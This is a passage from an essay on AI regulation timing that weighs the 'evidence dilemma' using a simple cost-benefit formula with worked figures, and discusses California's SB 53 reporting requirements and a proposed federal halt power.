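Acting early also has risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench a policy that doesn't work, while delay may leave people exposed to serious harm. The 1962 drug law shows that the first danger is real, since its requirements have lasted more than 60 years and may have kept some useful medicines from patients. Before the July incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that much stronger action might become justified, but only with better evidence of imminent danger and enough detail about it to write good rules.

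A rough comparison shows what the disagreement turns on. Waiting is worthwhile if

cost of the rule while it is in force > chance of harm × share of the harm the rule would prevent × size of the harm

If a rule costs $10 billion a year and would prevent half the damage from a disaster that has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, waiting a year makes sense only if the disaster would cost less than $400 billion. If the rule is so badly designed that it would prevent only 5 percent of the damage, that figure rises to $4 trillion. Supporters of early action usually stress the size of the harm, but the strongest sceptical argument concerns the quality of the rule. This calculation leaves out the possibilities that legislators would learn to write a better rule during the year and that some harms can never be repaired.

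California's SB 53 is an attempt to avoid the choice, because the safety frameworks and incident reports it requires give legislators evidence for writing stricter rules. Singer and colleagues regard it as a first step and want California to prepare for AI that improves itself. This approach costs little and would still be useful if the worst fears proved wrong. It works less well if the first clear evidence is the disaster itself, or if legislators need 42 months to act on the evidence they get. Congress could reduce that delay by passing a halt power and a reporting duty first, with a fixed date for deciding on the rest.
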